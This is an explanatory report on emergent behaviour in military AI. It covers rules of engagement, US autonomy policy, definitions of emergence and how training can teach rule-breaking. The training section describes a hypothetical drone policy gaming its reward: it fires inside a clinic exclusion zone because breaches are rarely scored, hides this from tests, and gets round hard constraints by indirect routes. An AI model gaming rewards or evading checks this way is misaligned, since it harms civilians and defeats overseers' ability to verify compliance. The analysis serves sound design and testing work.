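# Emergent behaviour in military AI: departures from operational plans and rules of engagement

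## Orders, rules of engagement and the AI systems expected to follow them

Emergent behaviour in military AI is behaviour that arises from interactions among a system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, and is hard to predict from the parts. It is often harmless, but it matters to a commander when it leads to a departure, meaning behaviour that falls outside the operational plan, the commander's intent or the rules of engagement (ROE). Departures also have more ordinary causes, such as a mistyped coordinate.

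The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Among other things, it requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". To tell whether a system has departed from its orders, one must know what the orders were, and a military unit works under several kinds at once.

### The layers of orders

The broadest limits come from the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customary rules that bind every party to a war and that no commander can waive. Forces must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must take feasible precautions and call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive relative to the military advantage. Clinics and hospitals have special protection.

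Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from competent authority on when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. They can never be looser than the law, and they are often much tighter, because governments have reasons beyond legality to hold fire, such as keeping an ally's support or protecting a ceasefire that is nearly ready. ROE limit the use of force but don't assign tasks, so a unit that does nothing will usually have complied with them.

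The operational plan sets out who does what, where and when in an operation. It rests on guesses about the enemy, the weather and the roads, and some of those guesses turn out wrong when subordinates can't reach the commander. Commanders therefore also state their intent, the purpose and desired end state of the operation, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. If a platoon ordered to cross a river by the north bridge finds it down and crosses by the south bridge, it has departed from the plan but served the intent. Most Western armies would expect the platoon's lieutenant to do this rather than wait at the ruined bridge.

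Departing from a plan may be good soldiering, but that latitude does not extend to the ROE. An officer who believes a restriction is defeating the mission can ask higher authority to lift it, but cannot lift it alone, and departing from the ROE is a breach even when it helps the mission. Self-defence may be treated differently, as national rules vary.

Human units get this wrong too, as Ramos (2026) acknowledges in the title *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos draws on the experience of a twenty-seven-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment over autonomous weapons.

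### Six drones on a supply road

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the layers. Six armed drones guard a supply road until 06:00 so that a relief convoy can pass. They may fire only on a vehicle that their software rates as at least 90% likely to be armed, and never within 300 metres of a clinic.

| Layer | In the drone case | How it usually reaches the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Protection of the clinic and of civilians on the road | Mostly through people: lawyers and planners who choose weapons, targets and no-strike lists |
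| Rules of engagement | The 90% threshold; the 300-metre limit | A confidence threshold; an exclusion zone on a map |
| Operational plan | Six drones, this road, until 06:00 | Patrol routes, tasks and a clock time |
| Commander's intent | The relief convoy gets through | A training objective, a written instruction, or nothing at all |

Suppose a lorry breaks an axle and the convoy will not arrive until 06:20. If the drones fly home at 06:00 as planned, they leave the convoy without cover. Staying departs from the plan but follows the commander's intent. It may also drain batteries that the commander needs for the next task, or keep the drones in airspace that the artillery takes over at 06:00, so a good subordinate reports such a change instead of simply making it.

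If an armed truck were waiting for the convoy 250 metres from the clinic, destroying it would fit the plan and serve the intent but break the ROE. If a different drone followed another armed truck ten kilometres into the hills and destroyed it at 95% confidence, it would stay within both limits on force but abandon the road.

The law also still applies after a target passes the two ROE tests. A pickup with a machine gun on its roof, 310 metres from the clinic, passes both but may belong to the local police. A human gunner would probably think of that, but the drones' software will distinguish armed vehicles from enemy ones only if somebody designed it to.

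### How an order becomes a setting

Soldiers receive orders as speech and text, and they fill the gaps from training and common sense. When a weapon is autonomous, the Department of Defense directive still puts the duty to follow the law of war and the ROE on the people who authorise, direct or operate it. The machine receives a translation of the orders, which can take several forms.

Some limits are explicit settings in the software. A target list names particular objects or types of object. A map boundary is a set of coordinates, which the software compares with its estimates of its own position and the target's. A time limit is a clock value. A confidence threshold applies to the output of a classifier, a program that gives an image a score between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.90, the software permits a shot at 0.90 but not at 0.89. A large advantage of such settings is that an engineer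 can read and check them before take-off.

They still leave room for error. Someone has to decide whether to measure the 300 metres from the clinic's wall or its centre, and whether to measure to the vehicle or to the edge of the blast. Someone also has to enter 06:00 as either local time or the universal time that military planners commonly use. The threshold is a subtler source of error, because a score of 0.90 means "90% likely" only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten vehicles with that score really are armed. Engineers who calibrated it on one country's trucks cannot assume that the calibration holds for another's.

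A training objective conveys a limit less directly. The developers write a formula that awards points, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to score more. They might give one point for every minute the road stays clear and subtract a hundred for a shot inside the clinic's zone. The penalty discourages the shot but doesn't rule it out, and whether the trained system ever fires there depends on everything else in the formula. A separate piece of code that blocks weapon release inside the zone prevents the shot whatever the score, as long as the map and the position fix are right.

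The newest way to give orders to an AI system is to write instructions for a language model, software that takes in text and produces text, including commands to other programs. An operator can type that the drones must keep the road open until the convoy has passed and must not fire near the clinic. The instruction can convey the purpose of the order, in this case letting the convoy pass, whereas an ordinary autopilot has no setting for this. However, the model receives the instruction as one more piece of text among reports, messages and map data, and no one can work out beforehand what the model will do with it in every situation.

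The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, distinguishes between "steerability" and "controllability", both of which a commander would want. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, while controllability is the ability to monitor what the system does and correct it. A well-built drone could be controllable without being very steerable if an operator can recall it at any moment but nobody managed to train it to pursue the commander's purpose.

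### The systems concerned

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still perform many tasks itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator and timing the shot.

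The classification therefore depends on who selects the targets, and the directive defines selection narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who marks three pickups leaving a quarry and sends the drones after them is using a semi-autonomous weapon. The order in the drone case covers any vehicle at or above 90%, which is a class of targets, so the six drones are autonomous weapons. They would probably need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons that operators supervise, chiefly those for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but an overnight watch on a road does not fit that description well. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous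 weapons" means and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting over.

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another without a human directing each one. For example, six drones flying over a road are a swarm if they divide the road among themselves and close the gap when one turns back with a weak battery, but not if each simply flies a fixed stretch.

Other systems never fire weapons. Decision-support tools sift sensor data and intelligence and propose targets, routes or plans to a human staff. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions, tools and sources of information. In the drone case, an agentic command system at headquarters, tasked with keeping the road open, might read incoming reports through the night and draft new orders for the drones.

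The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapon systems. A tool that only proposes a truck for attack therefore seems to fall outside it, though a mistake in the tool can also get the driver killed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close that gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the software that merges sensor feeds and picks targets, as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

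### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these systems by the human's place in the cycle of sensing, deciding and firing. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot fire until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Humans are *out of the loop* if nobody can step in between activation and strike. The directive's rough equivalents are semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without supervision.

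The labels do not guarantee a given level of human control. One operator with a veto over six drones is on the loop, but the veto may be of little use if two drones find targets at once and fire within four seconds. Jamming can cut the link and put the operator out of the loop even though nobody chose this. A person using a decision-support tool is always formally in the loop, but chooses among options that software has already selected.

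The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; its policy and definitions do not use the word "loop". A commander can arguably exercise that judgment hours ahead, by setting the area, the hours and the threshold. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break off or get further input from its operator. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording allies use: Britain has "appropriate human oversight", NATO has "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states argued jointly in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

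### "Failure" and "unintended engagement"

In the directive, the Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". The many possible causes include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, cyber-attack and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a system can fail without a broken part. The same entry defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon can't satisfy the definition simply by never firing.

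An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. These are three of the four layers. The definition omits the fourth, the plan, which makes sense because the term concerns only the use of force.

"Departure" is a broader term than "unintended engagement". Drones that go home at 06:00 while the convoy is still on the road have departed from the commander's intent, even though they have engaged nobody. A drone that hits an ambulance has clearly made an unintended engagement. A strike on the armed truck 250 metres from the clinic is harder to classify, because the commander wanted that kind of object destroyed but the ROE forbade striking it there. The strike counts as unintended if the blast causes unacceptable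 harm at the clinic. Otherwise, the answer depends on whether "intend" covers the place as well as the target, which the definition does not specify. A failure can also occur without a departure, as when a drone loses its spare radio and carries on with the job.

These definitions date from January 2023, and their replacement is overdue. The 2023 directive replaced a first version that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of War (the Pentagon now uses "Department of War" as a second name) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news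 agency Xinhua on reporting by the Washington Post.

The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added a notification requirement for such waivers to federal law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would go much further by writing the review process itself into law and requiring human supervision and a means of intervention, though Liang thought its passage uncertain. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new version would guard against it, whether it resulted from the weapons or from targeting recommendations by decision-support software.

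### How far fielding has gone

The six drones are somewhat ahead of ordinary American practice. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that the US military's AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drones are becoming more autonomous but still need significant involvement from pilots. Even so, Steckler, who drew on service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian experts, credits the narrow applications with significantly increasing the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran.

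Agentic command systems are arriving sooner than the road-guarding swarm. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project for battle management and targeting. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes how its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into structured options for commanders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. A commander who picks from those options is in the loop, but how much judgment the commander can exercise over an option that is seconds old depends on what the agents show of their sources and of the options they discarded.

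Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is not yet operating, and an interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for it. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 7 January 2027 as the latest date for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations. The new command needs legislation, but under the memorandum the defense secretary could delegate the authorities already available if none is passed.

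## What counts as emergent behaviour

Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, uses a definition of emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from interactions between a system's parts and "cannot easily be predicted or extrapolated" from them. The definition appears in his writing on defence AI for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022). Trusilo's example from nature is the ant colony, in which thousands of ants dig a complex structure underground.

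Suppose the six drones on the supply road each follow two rules: those in the air share the road equally, and each returns to base for a fresh battery when it has just enough charge to get there. A strong wind sends one drone home early. The other five patrol longer stretches at higher speed, so their batteries drain sooner and they leave early too. By 04:10 four of the six are on the ground and several kilometres of road have no cover. Neither rule specifies this gap in cover, and an engineer who tested one drone at a time would not have seen it.

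The first condition excludes behaviour that is only the sum of what the parts do, as when six drones photograph about six times as many vehicles as one. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call such behaviour "resultant". They reserve "emergent" for behaviour of a new kind, which has to be explained with concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation.

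The second condition is vaguer, because "easily" depends on who is predicting and with what tools. A definition from philosophy is stricter.

### Behaviour that only a simulation can reveal

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence for a system made of small parts that change over time according to a rule. A "macrostate", meaning a fact about the whole system, is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

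Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off debris before settling down after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells. The rule is simple, but as far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn that the growth stops was to run it. No general shortcut is possible, because one can build a universal computer inside the Game of Life, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt.

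In the drone case, the macrostate might be "part of the road has no cover at 04:10". If a planner can work that out from a formula for battery life, it isn't weakly emergent. If it depends on which drone turned back first, how far each had flown and how the wind changed, the planner may have to simulate the whole night minute by minute.

Predicting an open system's behaviour by simulation also requires advance knowledge of every outside influence on it, so Bedau calls such behaviour predictable only "in principle". For the drones, those influences include every gust, every lorry and every enemy decision.

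It is easier to estimate how often a behaviour occurs than to predict whether it will occur in a particular case. In the Game of Life, most random starting patterns soon produce a "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid. An observer can measure how often this happens without being able to tell whether a particular pattern will produce one. Similarly, testers who simulated ten thousand nights on the supply road might find that the drones leave it uncovered on 3% of them. The testers still could not predict whether this would happen on a given night, and the 3% estimate would be only as good as their assumptions about wind and traffic.

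### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns about both emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A termite colony can build a mound proficiently even if no single termite can, which is an emergent capability. It would also be odd to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts the colony's behaviour well. The paper ascribes goals only where this helps prediction, so an emergent goal doesn't require a group mind. A group may also behave as if it had a goal that it is bad at achieving.

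On the supply road, a lone drone loses sight of a truck that passes behind a hill, but a group of six can follow it all night by handing it over to one another, which is an emergent capability. A group can also have an emergent goal. Suppose that each drone flies low over any vehicle it has not identified, to get a better picture. Drivers take fright and turn round, and by 03:00 there is no traffic. An officer who assumed the drones were trying to close the road would predict their effects rather well, although no drone has that instruction and the commander wants the road open. Emergent goals are probably more awkward for a commander than emergent capabilities, because they can conflict with the commander's intent even when every drone follows its rules.

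In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Their nearest example was a 2014 swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. Their survey predates the failures in AI developers' evaluation programmes that came to light in July 2026.

Some researchers call an ability emergent if larger AI models have it and smaller ones lack it. This report does not use the word in that sense. A single drone can still show emergent behaviour as meant here, because its navigation, tracking and classification software are parts that interact with one another and with the surroundings.

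### Foreseen or unforeseen, within orders or outside them

Emergence is not a fault in itself. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that flexible collective problem-solving is a primary motivation for designs with several agents. Asking whether anyone foresaw the behaviour and whether it departed from orders separates out the harmful cases. "Foreseen" here means that the people who designed, tested or authorised the system expected the behaviour before the mission, at least as a type of event with a rough frequency.

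| | Within orders | Outside orders |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | The drones compare clocks, so all six still leave at 06:00 when one clock drifts | Position fixes can be 15 metres out, so testers expect a rare shot at a vehicle 290 metres from the clinic |
| Unforeseen | The drones drift towards a windward ridge, where rising air saves power, and still cover the whole road | One early battery change sets off others, until part of the road has no cover |

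The clocks in the top left cell are an example of emergence by design. Kopetz and colleagues describe a standard method in which every computer shares its clock reading, calculates a common time from all the readings and corrects its own clock. The common time stays reliable as long as the total number of clocks is more than three times the number of faulty ones. Six drones can therefore tolerate one faulty clock, and they would need a seventh to tolerate two. Engineers rely on this fault tolerance, which no single clock has.

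This report covers only the bottom right cell, which also includes behaviour that is not emergent. For example, a propeller that snaps without warning causes unforeseen behaviour outside orders.

### Malfunction, error, deception and initiative

A malfunction occurs when a part fails to meet its own specification, whereas emergent behaviour can arise even when every part works correctly. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of deadlock in a seat-reservation system. One type of process locks the payment record and then the seat, while another locks them in the opposite order. Each type works without error when run only with others of the same type. When both types run together, one process can hold the payment record while waiting for the seat, as the other holds the seat while waiting for the payment record, and both wait forever. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in a reference work on systems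 engineering, cites the 2003 US-Canada power blackout as a cascade of shutdowns without any equipment failure.

Richard and colleagues describe a military equivalent. Three AI agents separately plan supply, strike and reconnaissance for an operation. Each plan is valid, but they assume different force positions and timelines, so the defect exists only once someone combines the plans.

As a borderline case, suppose a battery gauge on one drone reads 5% low and sends it home early, which starts the chain of departures. If the specification allows a 5% error, no part has malfunctioned and the empty road is emergent. If it allows only 2%, the gauge has malfunctioned, but that explains only the first of the four departures. The other three are still emergent, and replacing the gauge would not remove the weakness that could cause them again on another windy night.

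Operator error is an action that the training or the manual ruled out, such as entering 06:00 in the wrong time zone. In the borderline case, an operator recalls one drone at 03:30 for an inspection, as the manual permits, and sets off the same chain of events. Nobody could have identified an error by the operator at the time. A warning in the manual against recalls in high wind would mean the designers had foreseen the problem, and the mistake would be the operator's.

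Enemy deception is harder to separate from emergent behaviour, because a clever enemy exploits the interactions between machines. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that safe collective behaviour depends on the integrity of the local information and coordination links between machines, and warn that adversaries are using AI too. Suppose the enemy parks a dummy rocket launcher at the north end of a road. A drone that photographs it and reports a launcher has been deceived. If the other drones then crowd north and leave the south end open, that result depends on how the drones share the road as well as on the dummy. The crowding is emergent if the drones' own side did not foresee it, even if the enemy did. This does little to excuse the designers, because the Department of Defense directive requires evidence that weapons function as anticipated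 against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

A known error rate belongs in the foreseen row. A commander who sets the threshold at 90% accepts that some of the vehicles above it will be unarmed. Nobody knows which vehicles those will be, but the type of error and its frequency are expected.

A borderline case arises when people know an error rate per look but not per night. Suppose the classifier wrongly scores an unarmed van above the threshold on 1% of looks, and the drones look at the same van a hundred times during the night. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real looks at the same van resemble each other, so the true probability would be lower, though probably still well above 1%. An engineer could have predicted this increase with simple arithmetic, so it is a design oversight and not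 emergence. It would be emergent if the number of looks depended on interactions between the six drones' flight paths that only a simulation could reveal.

Legitimate initiative also belongs in the bottom right cell, because it falls outside the plan and nobody expected the specific act. Richard and colleagues describe an agentic system that reorders a force's priorities as the situation changes. It may have responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the two "yield the same observable outcome". In the drone case, an agentic command system keeps the drones up after 06:00, and the late convoy gets through. If the system extended the patrol because it had read the report of the broken axle, it acted as a good lieutenant would, at least if it also told headquarters. If it extends every patrol that has an unidentified vehicle in view, it helped the convoy only by chance.

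The flight paths are identical in both cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to replay the night without the report of the broken axle. A system that exercised initiative should then bring the drones home at 06:00, and one with the unwanted habit would not.

### One drone or the whole swarm

Whether behaviour counts as unpredictable also depends on the level of analysis. Trusilo points out that the individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

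For example, suppose each of six drones guarding a road has a 5% chance of being out of action at any given moment, independently of the others. If each drone guards a fixed stretch, planners know where each one will be, but the whole road is covered only when all six are working. The probability of that is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the drones instead share the road freely and any five can cover it, nobody can say in advance where a particular drone will be, but the probability that at least five are working is about 97%.

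The same unpredictability can make the swarm harder to defend against. Trusilo gives the example of a swarm of Halcon's Hunter 2-S drones, which in a real deployment would likely use its individual members in innovative and hence unpredictable ways. Critics can reply that a swarm with unpredictable members lacks the transparency that military AI principles require. Trusilo considers each position valid at its own level, and concludes that the principles cannot simply call for predictability and reliability as properties a system either has or lacks.

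This is right, but the orders often determine which level matters. The plan requires the road to be covered but doesn't specify which drone must cover it, so the 97% is the relevant figure. The ROE apply to each shot, so a drone that fires 250 metres from the clinic has broken them no matter how well the other five perform.

The 97% figure also holds only if the drones drop out independently. In the battery example they did not, because sharing the road meant that one drone's absence caused the next. A rule that helps a swarm withstand single losses can therefore expose it to a rarer collapse.

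Kopetz and colleagues also show that deterministic parts can form a nondeterministic whole. In the reservation system, each process is fully deterministic, but if two processes request the same lock at exactly the same instant, the outcome depends on an unstable hardware state that nobody can predict, even in theory.

### Is the term worth keeping?

The computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International doubts that emergence is a property of systems. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he calls weak emergence "just a reflection of ignorance". For example, traffic jams look emergent until a modeller adds the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slow ones and have to brake. The model then explains the jams, so they count as resultant instead. On this view, two engineers could watch the same six drones, disagree about whether the behaviour was emergent, and both be right.

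Hermann Kopetz, who helped Rushby with that presentation, takes the opposite view in his work with Bondavalli and colleagues. They reject surprise as a test because it makes emergence a relation between the system and the observer. Deadlock is still emergent by their definition, even though computer scientists fully explained it around 1970, because waiting forever is not a property of any process in isolation. Bedau replies that the need to simulate does not come from human limits, since even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to run the steps.

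Bedau's reply is less secure than it sounds, because it relies on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's growth. Bedau concedes having no proof that none exists. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also records a philosophical objection to the principle, from Wilson (2013) among others, that a definition based on what one can derive can only be about knowledge. The paper offers an interpretation meant to avoid this objection.

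For military purposes, the dispute matters less than it seems to, because whether behaviour is "unforeseen" depends on the observer. Behaviour should count as unforeseen if the people who designed, tested and authorised the system did not foresee it before the mission began. The same departure can therefore be unforeseen only once. If the drones leave the road empty on Monday and nobody changes anything, the same behaviour on Tuesday belongs in the foreseen row.

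Another objection is that "emergent" covers too much. If the word applies to everything a trained network does, it does not distinguish any particular behaviour. Engineers do not write the rules inside such a network, and its outputs come from vast numbers of small calculations. The former defence secretary Ash Carter, whom Trusilo quotes, thought that this made literal transparency "completely impractical". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, contrasts current AI agents with older autonomous systems, which were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules.

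Bedau largely accepts the premise. He calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception", and even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify with respect to its molecules. This breadth does little harm if the term is always used with other criteria, and the two questions in the table are enough to sort most cases. A classifier that gives a pickup with a machine gun a score of 0.95 may be producing an emergent result, but its developers foresaw that result and the orders allow it. Emergence may also come in degrees. Hovda (2008), in *Quantifying Weak Emergence*, proposed measuring it by the amount of simulation needed for a derivation. On such a scale, a night with six interacting drones should rank well above a single photograph.

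The strongest practical objection is that "emergent" can serve as an excuse. A contractor whose drones abandoned the road would rather call the behaviour emergent than admit that nobody tested six drones in a high wind. SEBoK distinguishes properties that developers could have predicted but did not consider from those that are truly unpredictable, and Rushby suspects that most so-called emergent failures are of the first kind.

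Rushby attributes unwanted emergent behaviour to engineers' oversights. Engineers may verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, yet overlook that C can disturb the interaction between A and B. They may also miss a requirement because it makes sense only for the assembled system, such as "the road is never empty", which does not apply to a single drone. Rushby's remedies include systematic searches for hazards, strict separation of components that do not need to interact, monitoring that shuts down a component when it breaks an assumption, and designs that can tolerate faults the engineers missed.

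The definitions do not help the contractor either. If only a simulation could have revealed the behaviour, investigators can ask whether anyone ran one with all six drones and realistic weather. Kopetz and colleagues add that any difference in the behaviour of the whole must come from some difference in the parts or their interactions, which investigators can look for afterwards. American testers also already have to look for emergent behaviour, the very thing the contractor says occurred.

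## How training can teach a system to break its rules

In a trained system, the kind of oversight that Rushby describes is often in the formula used to score it. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as many points as possible under such a formula. Sometimes the system finds a way to score well that the designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming.

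### From a score to a behaviour

The algorithm trains a policy, usually a neural network, which takes in sensor readings and returns a probability for each action the drone could take next. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy flies a simulated night, picking each action at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The simulator awards or subtracts points after each action and adds them up.
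3. The algorithm compares the total with the average for similar nights.
4. It adjusts the network so that actions that preceded an above-average total become more probable, and actions that preceded a below-average total become less so.

Over millions of nights, training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour maximises the expected total number of points, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the number of points at step t. The rules of engagement affect the result only if someone has built them into the points or the simulator.

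The system can earn points for the commander's real purpose only once a night, depending on whether the convoy gets through. Developers therefore often add points for intermediate events that an expert considers useful, which is called reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". For their simulated air combat work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, they used a curriculum of gradually harder tasks, which can make shaping unnecessary.

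Suppose the drones' developers do use shaping. They award 10 points for destroying a threat and subtract 50 for firing within 300 metres of the clinic, so a forbidden shot that destroys a truck should lose 40 points. But the scoring program records only one breach in ten, perhaps because it compares positions with the map only at every tenth time step. The average penalty is then 5 points instead of 50, and each forbidden shot that destroys a truck gains 5 points on average. Holding fire earns nothing, so the algorithm makes the forbidden shot more likely.

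| Share of breaches recorded | Expected penalty | Average gain from a forbidden shot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | −40 |
| One in five | 10 | 0 |
| One in ten | 5 | +5 |

The training algorithm reinforces behaviour that scored well on average. The resulting policy does not weigh the chance that a violation will go unnoticed, and it need not contain any representation of the scoring program.

The developers could fix this by recording more than a fifth of breaches or by raising the penalty above 100, but either fix works only for the current point values. If a colleague later awards 60 points for a rocket launcher because it could destroy the whole convoy, a 50-point penalty no longer deters the shot, even if the program records every breach. A huge penalty can make the policy too cautious. Position fixes can be 15 metres out, so a policy that loses 10,000 points for a shot at 299 metres may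 learn to hold fire at 400 metres as well, or to avoid that end of the road.

The breach can also be hard to spot in tests. A truck inside the zone may drive out to where the drone can legally destroy it. Waiting earns 10 points multiplied by the probability that this happens, while shooting at once earns 5 on average, so waiting scores higher if the probability is above 50%. A well-trained policy would therefore wait when the truck is likely to drive out to where it can be legally destroyed, and shoot inside the zone when the truck is likely to escape. If testers used only slow trucks on the main road, the drone would hold its fire until they left the clinic's zone, and the tests would not reveal the breach.

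### What a hard constraint leaves open

A hard constraint, such as a block on weapon release near the clinic, sets the probability of the forbidden action to zero. If the constraint is active during training, the policy is never rewarded for a breach, and the recording rate no longer matters. If engineers add it only after training, a policy that has already learned to shoot there may keep circling the truck, unable to fire, and leave the rest of the road without cover.

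Even with an accurate map and position fix, such a constraint bars only the action it describes. The truck is still worth 10 points, and a drone might earn them by flying low to frighten the driver into leaving the zone through a queue of patients. It might also fire at 301 metres with a warhead whose fragments reach the clinic, or pass the coordinates to an artillery battery that has no such constraint. The developers can block each of these actions too, but only if someone thinks of it.

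Limits on movement are harder to enforce because an aircraft has momentum. If a jet is diving fast, software that waits until the minimum altitude to step in will act too late. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a system that continually calculates whether a backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft within its limits, and takes over gradually as the margin shrinks. The system kept the X-62A, a modified F-16, within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, although a human was flying.

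### AlphaDogfight and the missing rule

A well-known military case of training without a safety rule comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in August 2020. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other teams and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron had trained its agent for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents.

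The agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun head-on and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* adds that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. To prevent collisions, the training rules for human pilots require 500 feet of separation and forbid gunshots from angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris.

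The organisers had left this rule out of the simulation, so the algorithm did not trade it away for points the way the one in the clinic example did. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including the human's, "were violating routinely" these limits. Banger thought the agent still had an advantage, because his years of training under the rules had made him uncomfortable in such positions.

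The simulation did include a minimum altitude, which Heron's agents had hit in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron focused on avoiding this for the final, and its agent stayed above the minimum even when Banger took the last fight down close to it.

It is doubtful whether the head-on attacks count as specification gaming, since the people involved were happy with them. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest for DARPA, call them key to Heron's success. Banger said that in real combat he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". The limits are safety rules for peacetime training and would not apply in war. The trials are good evidence that an agent will ignore a rule absent from its training, but they did not test whether an agent would break rules of engagement its developers had tried to teach it. The tactic also benefited from perfect information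 about both aircraft, which a real jet does not have.

### Teaching the rules to the X-62A

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents in control of the X-62A. The agents first flew it in December 2022, according to The Washington Times (2024). In September 2023 they fought a piloted F-16 over California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air.

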